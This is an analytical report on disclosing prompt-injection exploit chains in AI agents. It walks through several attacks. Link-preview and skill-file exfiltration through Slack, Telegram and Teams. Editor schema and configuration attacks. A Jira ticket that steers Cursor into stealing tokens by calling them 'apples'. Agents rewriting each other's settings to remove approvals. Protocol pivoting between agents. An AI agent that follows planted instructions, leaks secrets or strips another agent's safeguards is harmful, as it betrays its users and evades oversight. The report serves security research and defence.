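The archived package also remains easy to find. In 2026 PolicyLayer's *Slack*, an entry in a security vendor's registry of MCP servers, still labelled it "Official", but gave the server an F for risk and warned that it can read text planted by an attacker and send data out. A developer searching for an official Slack server could see the label and read no further.

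Archiving doesn't change who owns the step. The owner of an archived GitHub repository can reopen it, so Anthropic could still have released a final version with the four lines. Rehberger at least knew whom to contact, which isn't always true of unmaintained projects. But once Anthropic had ruled out a patch, an embargo would only have kept users from protecting themselves. Publishing was the right decision, though it helped only the people who read the advisory or scanned their software.

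### PromptArmor's public test

The Slack server posted messages through a tool, so the host could ask for approval first. Many people now talk to an agent inside a chat app, where the agent's ordinary reply is a message that the platform may preview, so there is no separate posting action to approve.

In February 2026, PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* reported that OpenClaw, an agent that people run themselves and message through apps such as Telegram, was vulnerable to this attack in its default Telegram configuration. PromptArmor invited the public to test other combinations of agent and app on a website, AITextRisk.

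A tester gets an agent to send a message containing a link to the site, with some text added to the address. If the chat app fetches a preview, the site logs the request, the added text and the program that made the request, such as Slack's preview bot. The tester can then "claim" the log entry by reporting which agent wrote the message. Testers can also report combinations of agent and chat app that produced no request. PromptArmor uses the results to show the most common preview programs, the riskiest combinations and those that appear safe. Apostol's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* reports that the combinations that leaked include Microsoft Teams with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, and Slack with certain bots.

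One genuine log entry proves that a combination of agent and chat app can leak under some configuration, which helps a finder persuade a vendor. The totals are much weaker evidence, because people chose whether to take part, and a popular agent will collect more reports than an obscure one even if both leak equally often. Testers also supply the agent's name themselves. Reports that a combination is safe are the least reliable, because the tester may have turned previews off months earlier and forgotten. The test shows that the app fetches a link, but it doesn't check the first step of the attack, in which hidden instructions make the agent write one.

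A later PromptArmor demonstration, *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, does include the injection. It concerns an agent that works across a user's Microsoft email, files and Teams messages. The researchers put five malicious lines into an 81-line skill file, a set of reusable instructions that a user uploads. When the user asked for a review of the week's work, the agent sent the user a Teams message containing images from the attacker's site. The image addresses included links for downloading the user's files without a login. When the user opened the message, Teams requested the images, and the attacker received the links.

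The attack worked in all five trials of one injection. That is too few to establish a general success rate, but it does show that the chain's success wasn't a fluke. The attack needs slightly more from the victim than a preview leak does, since the user has to open the message. However, the message was private and went only to the user.

PromptArmor published this as a design risk, reasoning that each capability is harmless on its own, and reported a separate flaw in Cowork's sandbox to Microsoft as a vulnerability. It may have been too lenient in not calling the first problem a vulnerability as well. Microsoft promises in its documentation that Cowork asks permission before it sends an email or posts in Teams, but PromptArmor found that it doesn't ask when the recipient is the user. Microsoft can reasonably be held to that promise, and here it controls the agent, the chat platform and the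 file store.

PromptArmor wants chat platforms to give developers control over link previews, and agent developers to use that control or pass the choice to their users. Apostol reports that PromptArmor holds the platforms largely responsible for preventing preview leaks, but PromptArmor's own position divides the responsibility more evenly.

OpenClaw has a setting that turns off link previews in Telegram, and PromptArmor reports that no data reaches the test site once a user has turned them off. But OpenClaw's setup guide, *Telegram*, still listed previews as on by default in August 2026. The setting therefore doesn't protect most people, because a user has to know about the attack to have a reason to change it.

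### Repairs at the server, the platform and the host

The leak is easiest to fix in the MCP server. Its developer adds the two settings, and the agent's posts lose their thumbnails and titles, which few teams would miss. Rehberger also suggests a list of approved domains, so that links to a company's own documents could keep their previews. But each developer has to know to do this, and the developer of any new server may forget. The fix also reaches only people who install the new version, and an abandoned server won't get one.

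Slack could protect all of these users by fetching previews for an app's messages only when the app asks for them. This would cover the archived server without any action by Anthropic or its users. It would also remove previews from every existing app that relies on the default, such as a bot that posts news articles, until its developer updated it. Many such bots contain no language model, and Slack can't reliably tell which ones do. PromptArmor's proposal for separate preview settings in each chat or channel would disrupt fewer apps. An administrator could turn previews off where agents post and leave them on elsewhere, but somebody would have to keep the agents out of the other channels.

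The host is best placed to detect the theft because it handles both the private data and the outgoing message. Some AI developers already restrict which addresses an agent may open. Willison (2026) describes a rule that limited Claude's web-fetching tool to addresses that the user had typed or that Claude's search tool had returned. In practice, the tool could also follow links on pages it had already fetched, and the researcher Ayush Paul exploited this with a page of links for browsing profiles alphabetically. By choosing which links to follow, Claude revealed the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic told Paul that it had already found the problem internally, and Willison reports that the company fixed it by preventing the tool from following such links. According to Gend's *AI agent link safety*, OpenAI's agents automatically open only addresses that an independent crawler has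 already seen on the public web, and warn the user about any others.

A rule about pages the agent opens doesn't stop a preview leak, because the agent only posts text and Slack opens the page. The host would have to check the addresses in every message it passes to another tool. Workplace messages are full of links to new tickets and internal documents that no public crawler has seen, and if each one triggered a warning, people would soon get used to clicking past the warnings. Allowing any address the agent copied unchanged from something it read would reduce the warnings, but it would also make Paul's trick possible again, since an attacker could supply a link for each letter of the alphabet and have the agent post the ones that spell out the secret.

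Turning previews off at the server or the platform also leaves the agent's message in the channel, with the stolen data still in the link. If a colleague clicks the link, the data goes to the attacker. Only a check in the host, or a model that ignores the hidden instruction, would keep the link from being posted.

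## Chains through code editors and from one agent to another

Code editors, like chat platforms, act automatically on what an agent writes. When a file in an open project changes, the editor may request a web address the file contains or start a program the file names. The features predate AI assistants. In December 2025 the security researcher Ari Marzouk published IDEsaster, a collection of attacks that exploit these features through AI coding assistants. The name comes from IDE, or integrated development environment, a code editor with built-in tools for checking and running programs.

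### How an edited file sends data or runs a program

Marzouk's attacks begin with indirect prompt injection. The assistant reads planted text, perhaps in a project's documentation or a web page, and edits a file with its ordinary tools. The editor then processes that file as it normally would.

One attack steals data through JSON, a text format for settings and other structured information. A JSON file can give the web address of a schema, which describes the fields the file may contain. The editor downloads the schema so that it can suggest field names and underline mistakes. In the attack, the assistant reads a secret from the project and writes a JSON file. The file's schema address points to the attacker's website and has the secret added to the end. The editor requests the address, and the attacker finds the secret in the website's log.

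The theft works like a link preview, but the agent doesn't need a tool that sends anything. It only needs to write a file inside the project, which many developers let assistants do without approval. Requiring approval may not help, because Marzouk found that the editor can request the schema while the user is still previewing the proposed change, so the secret can leak even if the user rejects it.

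The other attack runs the attacker's code. Editors use outside programs for jobs such as checking a file for errors, and find each one through a setting that gives its location. The assistant writes the attacker's commands to a file and changes the setting to point to that file. The next time the editor checks some code, it runs those commands with the developer's permissions. This avoids any requirement that the assistant get approval before running commands, because the editor runs them instead.

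The Hacker News (2025) reported that Marzouk had found more than 30 vulnerabilities across more than ten products in six months, and that 24 of the vulnerabilities had CVE numbers. Marzouk was most surprised that several of the attack chains worked against every AI code editor tested. This is strong evidence about the last step of these chains, since the editors share the features that the attacks use, but it doesn't show how often a model would follow the planted text.

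### Who can change the editor

The affected products have different relationships to the editor in which the last step happens.

| Product | What it is | Who controls the editor |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | An assistant for VS Code and other editors | Microsoft, GitHub's parent company, makes VS Code |
| Junie | An assistant for JetBrains' editors | JetBrains, which also makes Junie |
| Zed | An editor with its own assistant | Zed's maker |
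| Cursor, Windsurf, Kiro | Editors built from VS Code's open-source code | Each maker controls its own version, and Microsoft the original |
| Roo Code, Cline | Extensions that add an assistant to VS Code | Microsoft |
| Claude Code | An agent that runs in a terminal, often beside an editor | Whichever company makes the user's editor |

A report about Copilot or Junie goes to a company that can change both the assistant and the editor, although a different team may be responsible for each. The makers of Cursor, Windsurf and Kiro can change their own editors without waiting for Microsoft. The makers of Roo Code and Cline can change only what their assistants write.

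Two of the responses fit this division. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which makes Kiro, published a security advisory. Anthropic, which doesn't control the editor that acts on Claude Code's files, added a warning to its documentation that Claude Code, when allowed to edit automatically, may alter configuration files that VS Code then executes. Anthropic recommends approving edits by hand and using VS Code's restricted mode for unfamiliar projects. The advice is accurate, but it leaves the fix to users, who lose much of the convenience of automatic editing if they follow it.

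### One editor repair or many assistant repairs

A fix in the editor protects its users whichever assistant they choose. VS Code downloads schemas by default, though a setting already lets users turn this off. Turning it off for everyone would remove suggestions and error checks from many configuration files. Restricting downloads to approved websites would be less disruptive, because most public schemas would still work and a company that hosts its own would have to add one address.

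The attack that changes a program's location is harder to stop this way, although VS Code has had a partial defence since 2021. When a developer opens an unfamiliar folder, the editor asks whether the developer trusts its authors. If the developer says no, the editor ignores settings in the folder that could make it run a program. But a developer working with an assistant has usually said yes before the assistant changes the setting. The editor could ask again whenever such a setting changes. Legitimate changes that colleagues share through the project's files would also trigger the question, though probably not often enough to annoy anyone.

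Microsoft, the editor's maker, doesn't own every feature that can run a program. Independent developers write extensions for other programming languages, and many of these extensions have their own settings for where to find a program. Microsoft could require developers to mark such settings as dangerous, but it would depend on them to do so correctly.

An assistant's maker can act sooner by requiring approval for edits to the files that control the editor. Those files have known names, so the list is manageable. But the approval step would interrupt developers whenever they ask the assistant to set up a project, since that involves writing settings files. The schema attack needs a different check because any JSON file can reference a schema. The assistant would have to examine what it was about to write and stop if it found an unfamiliar address. If the assistant can run commands, it may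 also be able to create the same file without using its editing tool.

More than ten companies would have to make these changes separately and keep up with each new editor feature. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted by ReversingLabs, wants vendors to reassess every feature of the underlying editor according to what an autonomous agent could do with it. Marzouk calls the general principle "Secure for AI" and discussed it in an interview with Resilient Cyber. VS Code asks developers whether they trust a project because a stranger's project could already misuse the editor's features before assistants were added. Krell's explanation, that features safe in human hands become unsafe when agents can use them, therefore slightly overstates how safe the old design was. Assistants add a way for a stranger to rewrite the project after the developer has answered the question.

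These two attacks are better fixed in the editor, because there are far fewer editors than assistants and the changes would take little away from users. Assistants need their own checks until the editors are fixed. Cursor, Windsurf and Kiro users would get a change to VS Code only when the makers of those editors adopted it or wrote their own.

### From a support ticket to a developer's editor

The planted text can also be outside the code. In August 2025 the security company Zenity demonstrated a chain that started in a customer support system and ended in Cursor. Many companies automatically copy support tickets into Jira, an Atlassian service that development teams use to track their work. At those companies, anyone who can write to customer support can put text into Jira without an account there.

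In the demonstration, a developer had connected Cursor to Jira through an MCP server and asked it to work on an issue. The issue contained instructions from the attacker, which Cursor followed. It searched the project for login tokens and sent them to the attacker. The researchers found that the model could treat an explicit request for secrets as suspicious, so they asked it to look for "apples" and described them in a way that matched the tokens.

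Cursor's maker replied that the problem was known. It advised users to review each MCP server before installing it and to connect only servers that read trusted content. That advice is hard to follow here because a developer could reasonably regard their employer's issue tracker as trusted content, and might not know that somebody in another department had connected it to the support desk.

Copying tickets into Jira also makes filtering by author less reliable. GitHub's lockdown mode works because GitHub can check whether an issue's author can change the code. Jira may list the author as the company account that copied the ticket. Cursor could identify the risky text only if the support system recorded that an outsider wrote it, Jira kept that record, and the MCP server passed it on, which would require three owners to cooperate.

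If Cursor had blocked all outgoing requests from its agent, the attacker could still have tried the schema attack, in which the editor itself makes the request. The chain would then have involved a support system, an issue tracker, an MCP server, a model and an old editor feature.

### Agents that change each other's settings

Many developers run two or more coding agents on the same computer. Johann Rehberger, who reported the Slack preview leak, had earlier shown that a prompt injection could make GitHub Copilot edit its own settings file and switch off the approvals it normally needed. Agent makers responded to attacks like this by preventing agents from changing their own settings. *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* (Willison, 2025) describes Rehberger's way around that protection, which is to make one agent change another's settings.

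Suppose a developer uses Copilot and later switches to Claude Code. Copilot reads a file with hidden instructions. It can't loosen its own restrictions, but it can write to Claude Code's configuration files, which it treats as ordinary files. It adds an entry for a new MCP server. Starting that server runs a command from the configuration, the behaviour OX Security objected to in the official SDKs. When the developer opens Claude Code, it may run the attacker's command. Claude Code can then change Copilot's settings, so each agent removes the other's restrictions.

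The second agent doesn't have to read any hostile text, because the attack arrives as a configuration change. A filter that checks the agent's documents and web pages for prompt injections would find nothing. The change also persists after the developer closes the first agent, so hours or days may pass between the injection and the harm. Investigators would probably start with the wrong product.

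GitHub could add Claude Code's files to the list that Copilot must not change without permission, and Anthropic could do the same for Copilot's. But every maker would then need a current list of every other maker's files, including those of newly released products. A shared standard for marking such files would be easier to maintain, but it would interrupt developers who ask one agent to configure another, which is a reasonable request.

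The agent whose settings are at risk could protect itself instead. Claude Code could keep a copy of its last approved configuration and ask the user about any difference before acting on it. This works against agents its maker doesn't know about, and against malicious programs that aren't agents, provided the attacker can't also change the copy. The copy is hard to protect when both agents run with the same user's rights. Running each agent in a sandbox, which limits the files it can change, solves this but makes it harder to use several agents on one project.

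Kaplan (2026), in *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents*, found that the attack still worked six months later, although agents had become better at protecting their own settings. Kaplan learned of Rehberger's demonstration only after writing up the experiments, so attackers could presumably find the attack independently too. This makes it hard to justify a long embargo while every agent maker prepares a fix.

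### Protocol pivoting

Agents can also affect each other by sending requests. Google introduced the Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A) in 2025 so that an agent could delegate work to an agent from another company. An organisation may use A2A between its agents and MCP between each agent and its tools.

Syed Anas Mohiuddin's preprint *Protocol Pivoting* (2026) examines attacks that use this combination. An attacker enters through one protocol, exploits the trust between components, and reaches something available only through another. Mohiuddin argues that each protocol's designers assumed it would operate alone.

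In one hypothetical case, a company has one agent that reads customers' email and another that looks up invoices. The mail agent can't open the invoice database, but it can ask the invoice agent for help through A2A. A customer's message contains a hidden instruction to fetch another customer's invoices. The mail agent passes this on as a task, and the invoice agent carries it out using an MCP server that holds the database password. *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP* (Antipov, 2026) explains that the receiving agent may check a request from a trusted internal component less strictly than outside input, and that each component is still performing its normal function.

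Checking the sender's identity doesn't solve this, because the mail agent did send the request. The invoice agent would need to check where the instruction came from, or require separate permission for the action. Antipov recommends treating messages from other agents as untrusted, checking the details of each request, authorising sensitive actions separately and limiting which network addresses a component can reach. If a person had to approve each lookup, the company would lose much of the benefit of delegating work to agents. It would be less disruptive to let the invoice agent return only the invoices of the customer whose message started the task, but the mail agent would have to pass on that customer's identity reliably.

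Mohiuddin calls protocol pivoting a new class of attack. Earlier research makes that debatable:

- In July 2025 the security company Lasso described "IdentityMesh". Security Boulevard (2025) reported that an attacker could start in one system connected through MCP and spread to every other system that the same agent could use. This has the same movement from a weak entry point to greater access, but with a single agent and a single protocol.
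- Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed how a malicious agent could manipulate another over a whole conversation, by exploiting the trust that agents often place in collaborators. The researchers found no vulnerability in A2A itself.
- Rehberger's attack gains another agent's powers through a configuration file, without using a protocol between the agents.

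All of them resemble what security researchers have called the "confused deputy" since the 1980s, a program with special rights that misuses them on behalf of someone who lacks them. Mohiuddin's addition is the crossing between two protocols. This matters for disclosure because the maintainers of MCP and A2A can each say that their own protocol worked correctly, but it doesn't seem to change the attack much. If the two agents in the example communicated through MCP instead of A2A, the customer's instruction would reach the database in the same way, and Antipov's recommendations would still apply. Calling the combination a "new class" is therefore too strong, though a name for it is useful.

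Mohiuddin has also submitted a proposal for written MCP security rules to the Internet Engineering Task Force. The proposal, *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), argues that the MCP specification has no binding security requirements. That overstates the gap, because the specification has a consent rule for hosts. The document is an Internet-Draft, which anyone may submit and which lapses after six months unless its authors renew it. This one was due to lapse on 3 December 2026.

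### What Google and Rapid7 repaired

Two vendors have CVE records for flaws connected with Mohiuddin's research. One flaw is in MCP Toolbox, Google's server for connecting agents to databases and other services. Google's entry in MITRE's CVE database, *Server-Side Request Forgery via Unrestricted HTTP Redirection in MCP Toolbox* (2026), credits Mohiuddin as the finder. In server-side request forgery, an attacker makes a server send requests to places the attacker can't reach directly, such as a company's internal network. The Toolbox checked user input but didn't restrict redirects, which are replies that send a program from one web address to another. An attacker or a prompt injection could supply a path that caused a redirect to an internal address, and the Toolbox would follow it.

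Google reserved the CVE number on 3 July 2026 and published the record on 31 July. The flaw affected versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0, and Antipov reports that Google fixed it in version 1.5.0. Users lose very little from the fix, since few tools depend on redirects to arbitrary addresses.

Google gave the flaw a CVSS score of 8.0. It rated the exposure and alteration of data in the Toolbox as high and the harm to other systems as none. The second rating is odd, because the flaw is mainly useful for reaching other systems. VulnCheck, by contrast, rated the harm to other systems as high for the Slack server. Analysts can draw the boundary between the vulnerable system and the rest so differently that their scores are little help in judging which chain is more dangerous.

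The other flaw was in a bulk data export server from the security company Rapid7. According to Antipov, the flaw let an attacker insert data into a query written in GraphQL, a language for requesting data from a service, and scored only 2.7.

As with the flaw in GitHub's lockdown mode, each record describes a mistake in one company's code that does not depend on a second protocol. Google could therefore repair its server without taking a position on whether protocol pivoting is new. Neither record covers the trust between agents. In the invoice example, the database server receives a valid request from an agent with permission to make it, so neither Google's fix nor Rapid7's would stop the customer from getting someone else's invoices.

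## Deciding who should receive the report

The finder of a chain like the invoice example has to choose recipients before any company has accepted responsibility. A company that could have stopped the attack may learn of it from the news if the finder leaves it out, but each added recipient makes the attack more likely to leak while it still works. The choice gets easier once the finder has tested which owners could stop the chain by changing their own part of it.

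### From a working chain to a list of recipients

The finder starts by reproducing the chain several times, because a model may follow a hidden instruction on one run and not on the next. These tests use fake secrets and accounts the finder controls. A run should count as a success only if the secret reaches the finder's website. The finder records the version of every product, which approvals were switched on and how many runs succeeded.

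The next job is to list the steps in the exploit chain and their owners. The company whose name is on a product can't always change the step that involves it. For example, a company may host an open-source server that someone else wrote. The author can fix the code, but the company has to install the fix.

The finder then asks whether each owner could break the chain alone or only make it rarer or less harmful. The finder can often simulate a repair by changing a setting or removing a tool, and then run the attack again. If the attack fails in all 20 runs, its true success rate could still be as high as about 14%, at the 95% confidence level. That uncertainty matters for a change such as better model training, which only makes the model less likely to follow the attacker's instructions. It matters less when the change removes the route altogether, for example by preventing the web request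 that would carry a password. The finder should also vary the attack, since a repair that protects one file may leave another exposed.

Calling a problem architectural is a poor reason to send the report to everybody, because one vendor could often stop the particular exploit chain. Anthropic, for example, could have stopped the Slack preview leak with four lines of code. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) warns against treating risks such as misplaced trust between agents as isolated problems that someone can patch at one interface or endpoint. That is right about the whole class of attacks, but often not about a particular chain.

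A party must act if the chain will keep working until that party changes something. If any one of several owners could break the chain, the finder should start with the one whose fix would protect the most users with the least disruption, and tell the others that they are the fallback. In some cases, no owner can break the chain alone. Microsoft's privacy labels, for example, work only if the makers of the server and the host both act.

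A party should know about the exploit chain if it can reduce the harm, or if its customers will ask about the attack after publication. It needs a description of what its own product does in the chain and the planned publication date, but not always a working attack.

Some people, such as members of a public developer forum, can do nothing useful before publication. Telling them early only adds to the number who could leak the attack or use it. Users are a harder case because they could often disconnect a tool or change a setting the same day. But nobody can warn all the users of a popular product privately, so warning them amounts to publishing.

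### A worked case with four owners

Suppose a small company sells a phone app. One of its programmers uses a code editor with a built-in agent, which runs on another company's model. The programmer has connected the editor to an MCP server that stores feedback from a public web form. An independent developer wrote both the server and the form. The editor can also post to the team's chat platform through a feature that the editor's maker built.

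The programmer asks the agent to summarise the week's feedback and post it to the team. One piece of feedback contains planted instructions. The agent follows them, opens the project's settings file and adds a link to the attacker's website to the summary, with the database password at the end of the address. The programmer approves the post because they had asked for one. The chat platform then fetches the link to make a preview, which sends the password to the attacker's website.

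A finder rebuilds this setup with a fake password and tries the changes each owner could make. The case is invented, including the results below.

| Change | Owner | Runs in which the secret arrived | Effect on the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 14 of 20 | |
| Leave out feedback that the team has marked as spam | Server's developer | 13 of 20, with unmarked feedback | Almost none |
| Use a more resistant model, to imitate better training | Model provider | 3 of 20 | Makes success less likely |
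| Ask before opening the settings file (the finder refuses) | Editor's maker | 0 of 20 for the password, 12 of 20 for source code | Protects one kind of secret |
| Turn off previews for the agent's posts | Editor's maker | 0 of 20 | Breaks it, unless a colleague clicks the link |
| Fetch previews for apps only on request | Chat platform | The finder can't test this | Should break it for users of every editor |

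The editor's maker must act because it wrote the code that posts to the chat platform, the platform already lets apps turn previews off, and the team would lose only some thumbnails by turning them off. Requiring approval before the agent opens the settings file would also help, but it wouldn't protect the source code.

The chat platform could also break the chain. Its repair would protect people who use other editors, but it would disrupt existing apps more. The platform should therefore know about the attack now, and it must act if the editor's maker refuses. The model provider should also know, because the results suggest that training would help a good deal, though three stolen passwords in 20 attempts is still far too many.

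While testing, the finder noticed that the server kept returning feedback after the team had marked it as spam. The server's developer should fix this ordinary bug, but the attacker doesn't need it. The developer could break the chain only by withholding all free text that strangers write, which would make the server useless.

The MCP maintainers are not on the list because, although the chain passes through an MCP server, it does not exploit a flaw in the protocol or its official code.

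The finder also considers warning the makers of six other editors that post to the same chat platform. Without tests, the finder can't tell which of them have the problem, and warning all six makers would tell six more companies about an attack that still works against the original editor. It would be better to try the attack on the most popular few and notify the makers of those that leak.

### The shared account and the separate reports

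All four recipients should get the same short account of the chain, so that they have the same facts even if they disagree about responsibility. The account gives the steps in order, the products and versions, the settings, and what data left by which route. It also names the recipients, lists the change the finder wants from each, and proposes a publication date. The editor's maker can then see that turning off previews is its job, and can't reasonably assume that the chat platform is handling it.

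A drawback of naming the recipients is that each company learns that three others have an unresolved problem, but here the steps would reveal the names anyway. The shared account leaves out the planted text and the spam bug because not every recipient needs them.

| Recipient | What only this recipient's report needs | Change requested |
|---|---|---|
| Editor's maker | The planted text, a recording of a full run and the results of both editor changes | Turn off previews for the agent's posts, and ask before opening files that hold passwords |
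| Chat platform | The web log showing the preview request, and the settings of the message that caused it | Let administrators turn off previews for agents |
| Model provider | The planted text, the whole conversation and the success rate for each model | Use the attack in training and testing |
| Server's developer | The steps that make spam reappear | Stop returning spam, and label feedback as text from outsiders |

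The editor's maker and the model provider get the planted text because neither could reproduce the attack without it. The chat platform's engineers don't need to know how to fool the model, because they can reproduce their part by posting any link with extra text at the end.

The separate reports also let each company follow its own procedures. The server's developer can release a fix for the spam bug as soon as it is ready, provided the announcement doesn't mention the chain. Waiting for the other three companies would leave users with a known bug for no benefit.

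### FLARE-AI and automatic routing

At present, a finder usually has to submit each of these reports separately. *FLARE-AI*, published in June 2026, compares 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, including forms from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, coordinating bodies such as CERT/CC, and public incident databases. Its researchers also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations.

Eight of the 12 systems have some process for coordinating with other organisations. But recipients don't share reports by default, and the researchers found little evidence that AI developers pass them to competitors, so the finder still has to notify each affected party. Several people had asked the researchers where to report flaws that involved more than one AI developer. The answer was often to use several systems, each with its own form. OpenAI's security form has seven fields, while the one from MITRE's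 AI security project has 53.

The forms can also omit what recipients most need. AI developers told the researchers that they need to know a model's version and how it was accessed, as well as its name, since people can use Claude through its website, through its API or inside a product such as Cursor. In the four-party case, the model provider would need to know that the attack ran inside the editor, because the editor adds its own instructions and tools. Recipients also called the finder's publication plans critical for deciding what to handle first, but only CERT/CC's and Google's forms cover them, so a finder should include the planned date even when the form has no place for it.

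The researchers built a system, also called FLARE-AI, to replace the repeated forms. It begins with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could misuse it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The system directs cases involving such material to specialist authorities. The first two answers determine which other questions appear. Six fields are required, and a detailed report can fill about 30.

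The result is a JSON-LD file, which labels each piece of information so that the recipient's software can sort it. If the finder names a model, the system adds that model's developer to the distribution list, along with relevant security teams, coordinators and incident databases. The finder chooses from dozens of possible recipients, and the system sends the report through a direct software connection or an official email address. Finders who prefer to handle the disclosure themselves can download the file. By default, the system keeps no copy.

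CERT/CC, MITRE, the AI Incident Database, Hugging Face, the OECD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all contributed to the design. *FLARE-AI* reports that several of them have committed to connecting their own systems to the routing. The others may not be connected, so a finder should still ask each recipient to confirm that the report has arrived.

This kind of routing suits a flaw that many products share better than it suits a composed chain. If a prompt gets past the safety training of five models, for example, each developer can repair its own model from the same report. *FLARE-AI* leaves supply-chain flaws, which spread through retrained models, shared training data or dependence on another company's service, to future work. In the four-party case, naming the model would send the report to its provider, which can make the attack less likely to succeed but can't rule it out. The editor's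 maker would receive the report only if the finder thought to add it and the system had an address for it. The system is designed to send developers the full technical details and incident databases only public information, so the chat platform would probably receive the planted text too.

A finder could avoid that by using the system for the shared account and sending the sensitive details separately. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had found, and their comments led to changes in the form, but nobody has yet measured whether the system gets flaws repaired sooner.

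### How often vendors respond

The best count of replies comes from *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, a study of AI email assistants. Wu, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported prompt injection flaws to 67 vendors, of which four make frameworks (ready-made code that developers use to build agents) and 63 make finished applications. All four framework makers acknowledged the risk, but only 18 of the application makers did, for a total of 22 vendors, or about a third.

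The disclosures led to 16 CVE numbers, but the flaws were still unrepaired when Wu and colleagues published, so they withheld the numbers, which would have helped attackers find vulnerable products. Vendors may acknowledge more of the reports, since some were still under review. But customers may still be at risk after a vendor acknowledges a flaw, or even after the flaw receives a CVE number.

The choice of recipients fits the test of who can break the chain. The 67 vendors notified all made frameworks or applications, although an email assistant also depends on a model and a mail provider. In controlled trials, the attack succeeded between 57.5% and 85% of the time, depending on the model, so changing the model reduced the risk without removing it. A check that the researchers added to the agent software stopped the attack in all 480 trials, though it may do worse against other attacks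 because they designed it for this one. The framework and application makers are the ones who could add this check, but the model developers should also know about the attack.

Reaching independent developers is harder. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested 414 MCP servers on the public internet and filed 68 security advisories. At the time of writing, 19 were public and 49 were still under embargo. Individuals had written most of the servers, and many of them had published neither a security policy nor a contact address. Padilla used GitHub's private advisory system where possible and otherwise opened an issue in the project's repository.

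Some authors repaired their servers within 24 hours, others didn't answer for weeks, and some had abandoned code that was still running in public. Padilla has not yet published response rates, so responses to the 68 advisories can't be compared with the 22 acknowledgements out of 67. It can also be hard to tell whether a server has been repaired. Of 464 servers Padilla found on one day in July 2026, 193 were gone three days later. A vulnerable server that disappears may come back at another address with the same flaw.

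Attackers can read issues in a public repository, so it is safer to use an issue only to ask for a private contact, without describing the flaw or naming the other products in the chain. In the four-party case, the independent developer is probably the hardest to reach, but the most important repair doesn't depend on their reply. If it did, the finder would have to look for another party who could make the repair, such as the platform that hosts the server.

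A well-organised project can respond much better. In *Compatibility at a Cost*, Yang, Bai and Lu (2026) used an automated tool to check whether the ten official MCP SDKs implement everything in the protocol's specification. The tool flagged 1,265 potential risks, and the researchers reported 26 of them.

| Where the reports went | Reports | Confirmed or acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| MCP's private channel on HackerOne, a platform for receiving security reports | 3 | 3 |
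| Python SDK maintainers | 20 | 15 |
| Go SDK maintainers | 2 | 1 |
| TypeScript SDK maintainers | 1 | 1 |

The maintainers marked the other five Python reports as duplicates of work already planned. The overall rate of 20 out of 26 is far higher than one in three, but the tasks were different. Yang and colleagues wrote to the maintainers of a single project, who could compare the code with a written rule, whereas a maker of an email assistant had to reproduce an attack and decide whether its own product was to blame.

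The reports to the SDK maintainers were public, so the researchers removed the exploit details and described each flaw as a missing feature. This could have made serious flaws look trivial. One report described how the Python SDK didn't check which authority had issued a login token, so it could send one server's token to another. The maintainers still gave that report their highest priority without seeing an attack. However, they also labelled it a good first task for new contributors, which doesn't suit a possible token leak.

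Reporting all 1,265 findings would have taken the researchers more than 500 hours, and the maintainers typically needed about two days to handle each report. The maintainers asked instead for tests they could run themselves, as part of a planned set of checks for every SDK. When one recipient has hundreds of similar flaws, a test is more useful than hundreds of reports. A test would help less in the four-party case, because none of the four companies could run the whole chain using only its own product.

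### Who receives reports about MCP

Anthropic created MCP, but reports of flaws in the protocol go to its maintainers. Model Context Protocol's *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) explains that the maintainers still control the protocol's technical direction and daily work, and that the move to the foundation didn't change who they are. The foundation's governing board decides on budgets, members and new projects, and has no part in repairing the protocol. Reports of flaws in Claude or in Anthropic's own hosts still go to Anthropic.

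Under Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy*, finders now report to the maintainers by filing a private GitHub advisory in the repository of the affected SDK or of the specification. This replaces the HackerOne channel that Yang and colleagues used. The policy also rules out reporting security flaws in public issues, so a finder shouldn't post edited public reports as the researchers did. If an SDK's maintainers trace the flaw to the specification, they take it up with the specification's maintainers. GitHub assigns the CVE number.

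The policy covers flaws in the specification and the official SDKs, including ways around login or permission checks, code that lets an attacker inject commands, leaked tokens, and one customer gaining access to another's data. A flaw in the independent feedback server would qualify only if it came from the SDK the server was built with.

The policy also excludes some flaws. A host often starts an MCP server as a program on the same computer and exchanges messages with it directly, an arrangement called stdio. The SDKs aren't designed to protect either program from the other, so if a flaw only lets one crash or stall the other, the maintainers want an ordinary bug report. The flaw counts as a security matter if an attacker can also reach the code over a network connection, or if the flaw lets a program escape from a sandbox. The full policy lists other behaviour that the maintainers consider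 intentional, and a finder should read that list before filing because it is a likely basis for a refusal.

Model Context Protocol's separate *Security Policy* for its repository of example servers describes them as teaching material and doesn't accept vulnerability reports about them. Someone who found another preview leak in one of these servers would therefore have no official place to report it, even if many people had installed the server.

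A finder who has filed an advisory but can't reach the right maintainer can ask MCP's Security Interest Group for help, which Model Context Protocol describes as part of the group's job. The group works in a Discord channel that anyone may join, so the request should give the advisory's number but not describe the flaw. The group helps with disclosure only for advisories filed against MCP's own repositories, so the finder in the four-party case would still have to contact the editor's maker and the chat platform directly, or ask a neutral coordinator to do it.

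## How vendors refuse responsibility and when they are right

In the four-party case, the editor's maker could answer that the programmer approved the chat message, and the chat platform could answer that its preview feature worked as designed. Both answers would be true, but the finder would still not know who would stop the attack.

A vendor refuses a report when it decides not to treat the reported behaviour as a vulnerability in its own product. This differs from abandoning a product, as Anthropic did with its archived Slack server, because a vendor that refuses a report still maintains the product and could change it. Vendors justify most published refusals of agent exploit chains on one of five grounds.

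| Ground for refusal | Strongest case for it | Question that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Intended behaviour | The product does what its documentation describes, and users rely on that | Could the vendor keep the useful part and make the harmful use harder? |
| The implementer's duty | Only the application's developer knows which input comes from strangers | Does the developer know about the danger, and is there a check that works? |
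| A trusted component | Anyone who installs a malicious component has already lost | Must the attacker control the component, or only text that passes through it? |
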